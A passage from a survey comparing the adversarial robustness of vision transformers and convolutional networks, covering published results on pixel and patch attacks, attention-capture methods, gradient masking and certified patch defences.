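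The comparison also covers only one pair of networks, one budget and one low-compute form of adversarial training. Bai and colleagues tested a second, smaller pair, but only on unusual photographs, not under attack. They did not report results for a DeiT-S with ReLU, which would show whether the transformer depends on a smooth activation as heavily as the ResNet does. They also did not test the GELU version of ResNet-50 without adversarial training, so DeiT-S's 4.3-point lead at a budget of 0.001 remains unexplained. Attention is a plausible cause, but so is augmentation, because DeiT-S was trained with three strong forms of it that the ResNet lacked.

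The two sides come closest to agreeing on that lead. Shao and colleagues made their main claim about networks without adversarial training at very small perturbation budgets, where Bai and colleagues also found the transformer ahead. The tie was between adversarially trained networks at a budget of 4/255.

### Attacks that leave nothing standing

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a ViT gives any protection against an attacker who has its weights. They ran six white-box attacks on ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pre-trained, like the ViTs, on a very large image collection. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, APGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and BPDA, which is designed for networks with misleading gradients. The perturbation budgets were 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and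 0.062 for ImageNet, or about eight and sixteen grey levels. Each attack used 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

Every network scored 0.0% under both APGD and Carlini–Wagner on both data sets, and the highest score under ordinary PGD was 1.8%. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that ViTs provide no additional security over CNNs, which is hard to dispute for attacks of this size.

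However, this result can't rank the networks, because they all scored zero. ViTs might need twice the perturbation that CNNs do to be fooled and still score zero at sixteen grey levels. The result doesn't show that the two designs are equally sensitive, and it is compatible with Shao and colleagues' finding at a budget about sixty times smaller.

The networks' scores differed only under the weaker attacks, and those differences don't separate attention from convolution either. Under FGSM on ImageNet, the largest Big Transfer model, which is convolutional, scored highest at 60.9%. The best ViT scored 29.8%, and the ordinary ResNet-50, also convolutional, came last at 11.8%. This suggests that size and pre-training mattered more than attention for this attack, but the Big Transfer model scored 0.0% under PGD, so its high FGSM score did not reflect real robustness.

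### A study that supports either side

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared ViTs and ResNets of several sizes, each pre-trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M (300 million images). This design answers much of the objection about size and data because it allows comparisons between networks of similar size trained on the same images, although the training recipes still differed.

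Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of one grey level, using FGSM and eight steps of PGD. The result depended on both the attack and the data:

- Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs appeared more robust than ResNets of equivalent size, and the difference was considerably larger under PGD.
- With ImageNet-21K, the ResNets were more robust to FGSM and the ViTs more robust to PGD.
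- With JFT-300M, robustness to FGSM mostly rose with network size. Under PGD, networks above 300 million parameters gained little from being larger.

One suggested explanation for FGSM's relative effectiveness against ViTs is their first layer, which applies a single large linear map to each patch. The gradient on the clean image then corresponds better to a pattern coordinated over a wide region, which helps an attack that has only one step. PGD's repeated steps remove this disadvantage for ViTs.

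In their closing summary, however, Bhojanapalli and colleagues call the two kinds of network "equally vulnerable" to PGD. This is fair as a broad description, since PGD badly damages all the models, but it omits the ViT advantage they report for the two smaller data sets. Readers can therefore cite the study for or against a transformer advantage, depending on whether they use the detailed results or the summary. Vatsa, Jain and Singh (2024), for example, cite it in *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* as finding a slight edge for transformers.

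The detailed results deserve more weight than the summary. They show that, without adversarial training, ViTs are somewhat more robust to very small perturbations, which agrees with the matched pair's results (22.1% against 17.8%). They also come from a fairly weak attack, whose eight steps combined can barely reach the perturbation budget, as in the PGD attack of Aldahdooh and colleagues.

### Whether a shared recipe is fair

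Shao and colleagues argue that a shared recipe can favour one design, and the adversarial training runs by Bai and colleagues support this. DeiT-S trained stably on the CNN recipe, which used the CNN's optimiser and no strong augmentation, but it did much worse. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, and strong augmentation made its training unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse too.

| Network | CNN recipe, 100 steps of PGD | Transformer's optimiser or augmentation |
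|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% | Collapsed or unstable |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% | Not reported |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 31.9% | 40.3% (both together) |

The GELU version of ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S by more than eight points on the CNN recipe, but DeiT-S wins on the transformer recipe because the ResNet can't train properly. If both networks had used the same recipe, there would have been a clear winner, determined by which recipe was chosen. They tie only when each keeps the optimiser and augmentation that suit it. In practice, the central result of Bai and colleagues comes close to Shao and colleagues' rule of giving each network its own best training, with size, data and training length held equal.

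In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) also object to the matched comparison of DeiT-S and ResNet-50, because cutting DeiT's usual 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation makes it underperform. The 300-epoch results that Bai and colleagues report for ordinary training support this objection. The longer schedule raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points for DeiT-S, to 79.9%, and by only 1.2 points for ResNet-50, to 78.1%. The two networks had equal clean accuracy at 100 epochs partly because the transformer had not finished improving. It is unknown whether longer adversarial training would also have favoured DeiT-S.

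Pinto and colleagues also doubt that parameter counts measure a network's capacity. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have about 307 and 305 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 uses smaller patches, so it processes four times as many and needs about 61 billion operations per image instead of 15 billion. Two networks with equal parameter counts may therefore differ greatly in what they can compute.

### Evidence from outside adversarial attacks

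Pinto and colleagues compared networks without changing their training recipes, and included ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design features from transformers. Their main experiments measured accuracy on unusual images, detection of images from unfamiliar classes, and how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Their conclusion that there is "no clear winner" often appears in discussions of adversarial robustness, but these experiments included no adversarial attacks.

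One of their experiments bears on the claim that attention leads a network to better features. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class, and fine-tuned thirteen networks on the combined images. All thirteen learned the digit and largely ignored the photograph. Accuracy stayed above 95% when the photographs were random but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digits were random. The transformers relied on the easiest cue even though they could attend to the whole image.

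Pinto and colleagues' results also weaken Bai and colleagues' claim that architecture explains transformers' advantage on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, even though it does not explain differences under attack. In Bai and colleagues' tests, DeiT-S scored 12.2% on this set and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%, or 6.3% with the best recipe they could find. But ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts ResNets at a disadvantage. Pinto and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, scored 52.6% on the same set, while Swin-B, a transformer that attends within small windows, scored 49.7% and ViT-B/16 scored only 24.2%. The three models have nearly equal parameter counts and the same pre-training data, yet the two transformers differ from each other far more than Swin-B differs from the CNN. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also reports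 that CNNs with suitable design changes can outperform transformers on shifted data.

These findings make it less likely that attention is a general source of robustness, but they don't carry over to adversarial attacks. ConvNeXt, which did well on unusual photographs, was no better than the older VGG16 in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack test.

### Later work

More recent discussions still rely on the 2021 measurements. Mondal and Jagtap present the results of Bai and colleagues and Mahmood and colleagues as the corrected view, without running new experiments. They write that CNNs "match or even outperform" ViTs against strong gradient-based attacks, but the matched pair supports only the claim that CNNs match ViTs.

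A theoretical result suggests one reason why attention might matter little after adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much simplified ViT with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. One patch of each image carries the class signal, a vector μ, and the others contain random noise. The attacker may move each patch by a distance of at most τ. When τ is small compared with the length of μ, training proceeds much as it would on clean images, and attention learns to pick out the signal. When τ is larger but still below a threshold proportional to the length of μ, the perturbations cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise. The attention weights then stay almost equal, and the network behaves like a linear model that averages its patches.

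The simplified network can still be robust in both cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough training data and a strong enough signal, its error rate under attack is at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}\right)^2\right)$$

where *C* is a constant, *d* is the number of values in each patch and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. The bound weakens as τ approaches the length of the signal. If something similar happens in full-sized networks, adversarial training would suppress the very component that distinguishes a ViT, and a tie with a good CNN would be less surprising. But the theorem covers neither a deep network such as DeiT-S nor a direct comparison with a CNN, so this remains a conjecture.

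Vatsa and colleagues question all of these comparisons for a different reason. Most use attacks originally developed for CNNs, so equal accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack would not rule out a weakness that only an attack on the attention mechanism can exploit.

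## The case that attention has weaknesses of its own

An adversarial patch can line up exactly with one of the 16×16-pixel squares that a ViT turns into tokens, which gives the attacker full control of that token's input. Three groups tested such attacks in 2021 and 2022, and all found ViTs easier to fool than CNNs. Tiny perturbations spread over the whole image usually give the opposite result.

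### How one token captures attention

A self-attention layer in such a ViT divides each query's attention among 197 tokens, the class token included. If all their scores, the scaled dot products that go into the softmax, are equal, each token receives 1/197 of the weight, or 0.5%. Raising one token's score by 5 increases its share to

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+196}=\frac{148}{148+196}\approx 43\%$$

Raising it by 8 gives a share of about 94%, which leaves 6% for the other 196 tokens combined.

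This calculation covers one query, but every query in an attention head is compared with the same key for the attacked token. If the queries point in similar directions, a single change to that key raises the token's score for all of them. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with random tokens, one of which the attacker could alter. The attack counted as successful if at least 95% of the queries put at least 99% of their attention on that token. It needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the average input was far from zero. In the last case the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving one key towards the queries makes it the best match for nearly all of them.

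Trained networks appear to meet these conditions. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the combined query and key matrices in the first layer of DeiT-B, Lovisotto and colleagues measured a largest singular value of 175, compared with 0.8 before training.

Changing the input can alter attention weights but not a convolution's weights, which are fixed after training. A change to one pixel also spreads more slowly through a convolutional network. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, it affects 9 positions in the next layer and 25 in the one after, whereas an attacked token affects all the others in a single attention layer.

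### One patch against matched networks

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) provides the most closely controlled comparison. It pairs DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18, with both ResNets trained using exactly the DeiT recipe. The attacker could set every pixel in one to four of the ViT's input patches to any value. The attack started from random noise and took 10,000 gradient steps to raise the cross-entropy loss, with no term aimed at attention. The table gives attack success rates on images that both networks in a pair had classified correctly.

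| Squares attacked | Share of image | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 99.9% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

The gap remained when the attacker had to make the model predict a specific wrong class, with a single patch succeeding on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet50.

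Natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, harm DeiT-small less than ResNet50, unlike optimised perturbations. When Gu and colleagues corrupted 96 of the 196 squares this way, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet50 misclassified 18.2%. Attention maps showed that the transformer gave the damaged squares little weight. Computing weights from the image therefore seems to help a ViT ignore a useless square, but also to let an attacker give one square too much weight.

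The patch's position matters more for CNNs. The attack worked about equally well everywhere on DeiT-tiny, but it worked best near the centre on ResNet18. Photographs usually show their subject in the middle, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet with images whose subject was in a corner. The centre was still the weakest spot, probably because central pixels affect more of a CNN's later units.

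### Why alignment with the grid matters

A ViT's first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight that depends on the pixel's position within its 16-by-16 square. If the attacker moves a finished adversarial patch by exactly 16 pixels, the pattern lands in the neighbouring square and each pixel gets the same weight as before. Only the position vector that the network adds to the token changes. If the patch moves by one pixel, nearly every pixel gets its neighbour's weight, and a strip of the pattern crosses into the next square.

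Adversarial patches made for DeiT-tiny still fooled it on 29.2% of images after a shift of 16 pixels, but on only 2.5% after a shift of one pixel. For DeiT-small, the figures were 8.4% and 0.3%. Shifted patches almost never fooled the ResNets, whatever the distance.

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) concludes from such results that earlier ViT patches had to line up precisely with the grid, which is true when a finished patch is moved but too strong as a general rule. When Gu and colleagues optimised a patch for a random position, so that it could straddle several squares, its success rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, compared with 61.5% for an aligned patch, and the transformer was still easier to fool than the ResNet. Someone putting a sticker on a real object can't control its position to the pixel, so the results for aligned patches overstate the practical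 danger.

### Attacks that target attention directly

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack specifically for transformers. It first finds the square whose token receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then changes the pixels in that square without limit to increase

$$J = J_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

$J_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $a_p^{(l,h,i)}$ is the attention that token *i* gives to the attacked token *p* in head *h* of layer *l*, and α is 0.002. When the gradients of the two terms conflict, the attack removes the part of the attention gradient that works against misclassification.

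The attention term made little difference. Under a one-square attack, DeiT-B had a robust accuracy of 22.1% with the cross-entropy alone and 19.0% with the full method. Adding the cross-entropy and attention terms without the correction made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%. The choice of square also mattered little. Attacking a random square reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.4%, compared with 6.3% for the most attended square.

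Fu and colleagues compared published DeiT and ResNet weights on 2,500 ImageNet images by attacking small squares of each image. For ResNets, they chose the square with the largest gradients. When the attack used only the cross-entropy loss, attacking one square reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The same DeiT-S had been 18.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50 under PGD with a budget of 0.001 (on the 0–1 scale). The largest pair, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, nearly tied at 22.1% and 22.6%, but attacking a second square reduced them to 1.3% and 7.4%.

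Two variants of the attack limit how many pixels may change or how far each may move. They show when the order reverses:

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S robust accuracy | ResNet-50 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels in one square | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 150 pixels in one square | 26.8% | 30.7% |
| About 250 pixels in one square | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| About 250 pixels anywhere in the image | 3.6% | 0.2% |
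| One whole square, by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One whole square, by at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |

DeiT-S does worse than ResNet-50 only when the attacker can make large changes to most of one token. This fits the idea of attention capture, because scattered or faint changes can't move any single key very far.

Gu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues reached opposite results on faint patches. By changing one square of each image by about eight grey levels, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on only 2.9%. Fu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny more robust than ResNet-18 at that strength. The ResNets were trained differently, since Gu and colleagues used the DeiT recipe for theirs. Fu and colleagues also searched for the ResNet's most sensitive square, which matters because the network is weakest near the centre. Either difference could explain the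 conflict.

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18, the only pair Fu and colleagues tested with it. After training at 4/255, DeiT-Ti had 22.5% accuracy and ResNet-18 had 23.5% when one square was attacked. With two squares attacked, accuracy fell to 6.3% for DeiT-Ti and 11.6% for ResNet-18.

Lovisotto and colleagues suggest why Patch-Fool's attention term adds so little. When the softmax already gives most of the weight to a few tokens, small changes in the scores hardly alter the weights, so the gradient through the weights is tiny. In a check on one photograph, it was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. An attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient therefore treats the weights as almost constant. Patch-Fool's extra term has the same problem because it measures attention after the softmax.

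Their own attack, Attention-Fool, raises the scores before the softmax. For head *h* of layer *l*, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}_{kq}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

which is the average score that the *n* queries give to the attacked token $i^*$. The attack rescales queries and keys so that heads are comparable, then combines the heads and layers with a smooth maximum. This favours capturing a few heads completely over shifting all of them slightly. A second version counts only the class token's query.

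The attacker could set the pixels of one 16×16 patch in the top-left corner to any value. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images after 250 steps of PGD with momentum. Its last column uses the class-token version. "384" marks networks that take 384×384-pixel images, where the patch covers 0.17% of the image.

| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy only | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
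| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | Not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The ViTs again do worse even when the attack uses only the cross-entropy. The size of the gap is less reliable, because placing the patch in a corner favours the CNN. Lovisotto and colleagues warn that a central patch could hurt the ResNet more, and Fu and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 24.0% by choosing which square to attack. At the standard image size, a random-search attack that uses no gradients produced the same ranking, with accuracies of 70.8% for ResNet-50, 57.3% for DeiT-B and 49.8% for ViT-B. The ResNet's lead is therefore unlikely to come from gradients that are hard to follow.

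The clearest demonstration of capture involves DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a CNN into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64 patch, covering less than 0.64% of the image, near a corner of each of 100 photographs. In one test, they designed the patch only to increase the attention that one token received in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output. For the version of DETR built on ResNet101, this reduced mean average precision, the standard detection score, from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100. Attacking the output alone reduced it only to 31.8. The scoring excluded boxes that lay mostly over the patch, so the patch was suppressing detections elsewhere in the image. The attention-only attack was weaker against the version built on ResNet50, where it left a score of 29.5.

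### How far attention is to blame

The weakness seems to come from attention across the whole image rather than from the patch grid. Gu and colleagues tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into the same squares but mixes them with weights fixed after training. Attacking one square fooled it on 31.4% of images, almost the same rate as for ResNet50. Swin, which uses small attention windows, was also about as robust as the CNNs.

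A simple change to the softmax supports this explanation. Gu and colleagues divided all the scores by a temperature *T* greater than 1, which evens out the weights. At *T* = 2, for example, a score advantage of 8 counts as only 4, and the attacked token's share in the earlier calculation drops from 94% to 22%. Such smoothing made DeiT more robust to patches and rarely reduced its clean accuracy.

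An attacked patch usually captures only part of the model's attention, however. The formal argument for smoothing assumes that the attacked token receives nearly all the attention, but Gu and colleagues' attention maps still centre mostly on the object. They also used gradients to measure how strongly the prediction depended on each pixel. The attacked patch covered 0.5% of the image and accounted for 2.0% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.4% in ResNet50. Gradients are not the same as attention weights, but these figures suggest that the patch draws DeiT-small's attention strongly without capturing all of it.

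Training also has a large effect. ViT-B-384 and DeiT-B-384 have essentially the same architecture, but in tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, one small patch reduced accuracy to 1.9% for ViT-B-384 and 40.6% for DeiT-B-384.

### Texture patches and augmentation

Bai and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking with the Texture Patch Attack, which draws on a dictionary of textures and optimises the pattern of each patch. They allowed four patches covering up to 10% of the image. In their matched pair of networks without adversarial training, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 47.7% and ResNet-50 had 19.7%.

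Bai and colleagues suspected that data augmentation explained DeiT-S's advantage over ResNet-50 against patch attacks. CutMix trains a network on images with rectangles pasted in from other images, and only DeiT-S had trained with it. Under patch attack, ResNet-50 reached 49.1% accuracy with CutMix alone and 52.4% with both CutMix and RandAug. With all three of DeiT's augmentations it reached 48.6%, slightly ahead of DeiT-S. Under a stronger attack with ten patches, the best ResNet kept 34.5% accuracy and DeiT-S 28.9%.

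Augmentation therefore made a difference of up to 33 points, more than the original gap of 28. But the Texture Patch Attack is weak given how much of the image it may cover. It failed against DeiT-S on almost half the images, whereas Gu and colleagues fooled the same model every time by optimising the pixels in four squares, or 2% of the image. Bai and colleagues' test shows that CutMix helps against pasted textures, but it is little evidence of how well CutMix works against an attacker who tries to capture attention.

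The two studies also conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Gu and colleagues trained their ResNets with DeiT's augmentation, and in both studies a ResNet trained that way was at least as robust to patches as the transformer. But augmentation can't be the only reason for the CNNs' lead. The ResNet-50 that Fu and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 76.2%, close to the 76.9% that Bai and colleagues obtained without augmentation, yet was still more robust than DeiT-S when the attacker controlled a whole square.

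### Using tokens for a certified defence

The division into tokens can also help a defender. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, built on a method called derandomised smoothing, which classifies an image many times while hiding most of it:

1. Keep one vertical strip, 19 pixels wide, and mask everything else.
2. Classify the masked image, and repeat for all 224 starting positions. Strips that run off one side continue on the other.
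3. Predict the class that wins the most votes.

A patch of *m*×*m* pixels can touch at most Δ = *m* + 19 − 1 strips. Suppose the attacker changes all those votes from the winning class *c* to its closest rival. The margin then shrinks by 2Δ, so the prediction is guaranteed if

$$n_c > \max_{c'\neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class *c*. A 32×32 patch, about 2% of the image, touches at most 50 strips, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes. If it leads by 170 to 54, even the worst patch leaves it ahead by 120 to 104. The certificate allows for complete capture of attention in every strip that the patch touches, but the patch can't influence the others because the network classifies each strip separately.

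A CNN has to process the masked pixels and combine information across them over many layers, but a ViT can drop the tokens of fully masked squares. A 19-pixel strip crosses two or three of the 14 columns of squares, so only 28 or 42 of the 196 image tokens remain.

| Network classifying the strips | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
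| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

Salman and colleagues found that dropping the tokens barely changes accuracy, so it explains the time saved but not the stronger guarantee. The guarantee improves because ViTs classify narrow strips more accurately, with ViT-S beating ResNet-50 by up to 12 points. Starting strips at only every tenth position cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and left its certified accuracy at 36.9%. An ordinary ResNet-50 with no defence takes 0.67 seconds.

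### Realistic patches on newer models

More recent work has tested patches that someone could print and wear. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a method for hiding people from CNN-based detectors. The method adds clothing-like creases to the patch while optimising it. They fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 networks to classify whether an image contains a person, then measured how often the patch made each network miss the person. The rate was 40.0% for a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, 66.4% for one pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1K, 99.97% for DINO, which learned its features without labels, and 65.2% for its successor DINOv3.

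Cools and colleagues present these figures as evidence that patches transfer from CNNs to ViTs. However, their method section lists separate optimisation steps for each target ViT, with a loss based on the probability that kind of classifier assigns to "person". Evidently the method for making patches transferred between architectures, rather than a finished patch. The effect of pre-training is also uncertain, because the study uses only one network for each type and reports DINOv3's clean accuracy as 81.0% in one table and 94.2% in another.

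During testing, the patches were 30% to 60% of the image's size, far larger than a single token, and could have hidden much of the person. Cools and colleagues didn't test a CNN classifier or a random patch of the same size, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from a weakness of attention and how much from covering the subject. They ran all their tests digitally. Among other recent attacks, they cite *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam and colleagues, 2025), which uses several cooperating patches against deformable transformers, models that attend to a few selected points instead of all tokens.

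## Whether the ranking depends on the attack and its size

Patch attacks reversed the usual ranking by making large changes to a few tokens. Among attacks that make faint changes across the whole image, the ranking also depends on the size of the changes and how the attacker searches for them. Shao and colleagues' results show both effects because they attacked the same published networks under several limits on the size of the changes, using both 40-step PGD and AutoAttack.

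### How the gap changes with the budget

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with budgets on the 0–1 scale, where one grey level is about 0.004.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | PGD, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | PGD, 0.005 | AutoAttack, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 24.6 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
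| DeiT-S/16 | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 12.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

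Under AutoAttack, ViT-S/16's accuracy lead over ResNet50-32x4d shrinks from 34.9 points at a perturbation size of 0.001 to 5.8 points at 0.003 and 0.5 points at 0.005. At 0.003, which is less than one grey level, no CNN in the study keeps more than 0.6% accuracy. Two ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimisation retain the most accuracy as the perturbation grows. The one with 16×16 patches keeps 26.0% at 0.003 and 8.4% at 0.005, and the one with 32×32 patches keeps 23.6% and 9.7%, but both are below 1% at 0.01.

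Because accuracy can't fall below zero, the gap in points can shrink even when one network remains more sensitive. The size of the change each network tolerates is a more informative comparison. Interpolation between the AutoAttack results puts the budget that halves clean accuracy at roughly 0.0013 for ViT-S/16 and 0.0005 for the ResNet. The ViT therefore tolerates a change two to three times as large, which is similar to the ratio that Benz and colleagues found with the Boundary Attack. But both budgets are well under half a grey level, so an attacker who can change pixels by a few levels defeats either network.

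The size of the gap also depends on the images. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.003. Its accuracy was 62.4%, about three points above a wide ResNet's 59.2%. On ImageNet, the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d under PGD at the same budget was 21 points.

Attention does not explain the whole ranking at small budgets. MLP-Mixer has no attention layers, yet in tests by Shao and colleagues it keeps more accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001 than DeiT-S or DeiT-B, with all three trained on ImageNet alone. Like the ViT, Mixer divides images into patches, which may contribute to the advantage, but a single Mixer network can't establish that.

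### Weak attacks and gradient masking

Changing the attack can change the ranking even at a fixed budget. At a budget of 0.001, Swin-S is almost 12 points ahead of ResNet50-32x4d under PGD but five points behind it under AutoAttack. The larger Swin-B drops from 38.8% under PGD to 2.4% under AutoAttack, the lowest AutoAttack result at this budget for any network in the study. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S tie at 48.9% under PGD but differ by almost ten points under AutoAttack.

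PGD overstates robust accuracy by different amounts for different networks, so it can misrank them. Compared with AutoAttack at 0.001, it overstates the accuracy of ViT-S/16 by 7 points, the ResNet by 15, ConvNeXt-S by 27 and Swin-S by 32. The size of the error depends on training as well as architecture. DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 have the same architecture, but PGD overstates the accuracy of DeiT-B by 26 points and that of ViT-B/16 by 9. A comparison that relies on PGD alone therefore partly measures how effective PGD is against each network.

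PGD also makes the ViT advantage seem to last over a wider range of perturbation budgets. At 0.003, ViT-S/16 leads the ResNet by 21 points under PGD, almost four times its lead under AutoAttack. At 0.001, PGD understates the lead, giving 27 points instead of AutoAttack's 35, so stronger attacks do not always favour CNNs.

The differences can be even larger when PGD takes only a few steps. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) used a perturbation budget of 2/255 to attack a ViT-B fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 46.6% under FGSM, 27.5% under four-step PGD and 2.1% under AutoAttack.

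An attack can fail because of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients. This happens when a network's gradients are too small, noisy or misleading to guide the attacker, even though effective perturbations exist. The network then looks robust to PGD when it isn't. If gradient masking were more severe in ViTs than in CNNs, the early comparisons would have found a robustness advantage that ViTs don't have.

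The longer PGD runs by Shao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, rule out too few steps as the explanation, but not gradient masking, because an attack following misleading gradients would stay stuck at a low loss however many steps it took. As a further check, they raised the perturbation budget to 0.1, and PGD reduced the ViTs' accuracy to 0.0%, as expected if the gradients are usable. In their transfer attacks, perturbations made on CNNs rarely fooled the ViTs.

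AutoAttack is the most useful check for gradient masking, because it varies the loss function and includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It reduced the plain ViTs' accuracy less than the ResNet's, whereas it should have reduced it more if masking had produced the ViTs' lead. For Swin-S, the suspicion of masking was justified, since most of its apparent robustness to PGD disappeared under AutoAttack.

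In the same study, Shao and colleagues also tested ADef, an attack that bends an image slightly instead of altering pixel values directly. ViT-S/16 had 12.4% accuracy under this attack, and four CNNs had between 10.8% and 11.8%. They regard this as consistent with their other results. But if they used their usual 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test shows no clear difference between the ViT and the best CNN.

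### Attacks on magnitude and phase

Kim and colleagues suspected that pixel attacks are biased against CNNs because they work mainly through high frequencies. They therefore built an attack that can change an image in three ways, two of which act on its wave patterns. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ describes each pattern by a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If *M* and φ hold the magnitudes and phases of image *X*, the attacked image before a final clip to the legal pixel range is

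$$X'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{(M\odot\delta_{\text{mag}})\,e^{\,j(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

The magnitude attack multiplies the strength of each pattern by a factor in $\delta_{\text{mag}}$, with negative results set to zero. The phase attack adds an angle and so slides the pattern sideways. Adding 0.1 radians moves a pattern that repeats every 56 pixels by about 0.9 pixels, but it moves one that repeats every 4 pixels by only 0.06. The pixel attack leaves both alone and adds $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$ directly. In their main experiments Kim and colleagues used one type of change at a time and searched for the values that minimise

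$$\lambda\cdot L_2(X',X)-\text{CE}(f(X'),y)$$

The first term penalises the distance from the original image, and the second rewards a high cross-entropy loss on the correct class *y*. A larger λ gives a weaker attack.

A common budget would not make these attacks comparable. A limit on angles has no equivalent in grey levels, and the same phase shift alters the pixels more when the pattern is strong. Kim and colleagues instead compared attacks that damage image quality equally, as measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). On the 0–1 scale, this is

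$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

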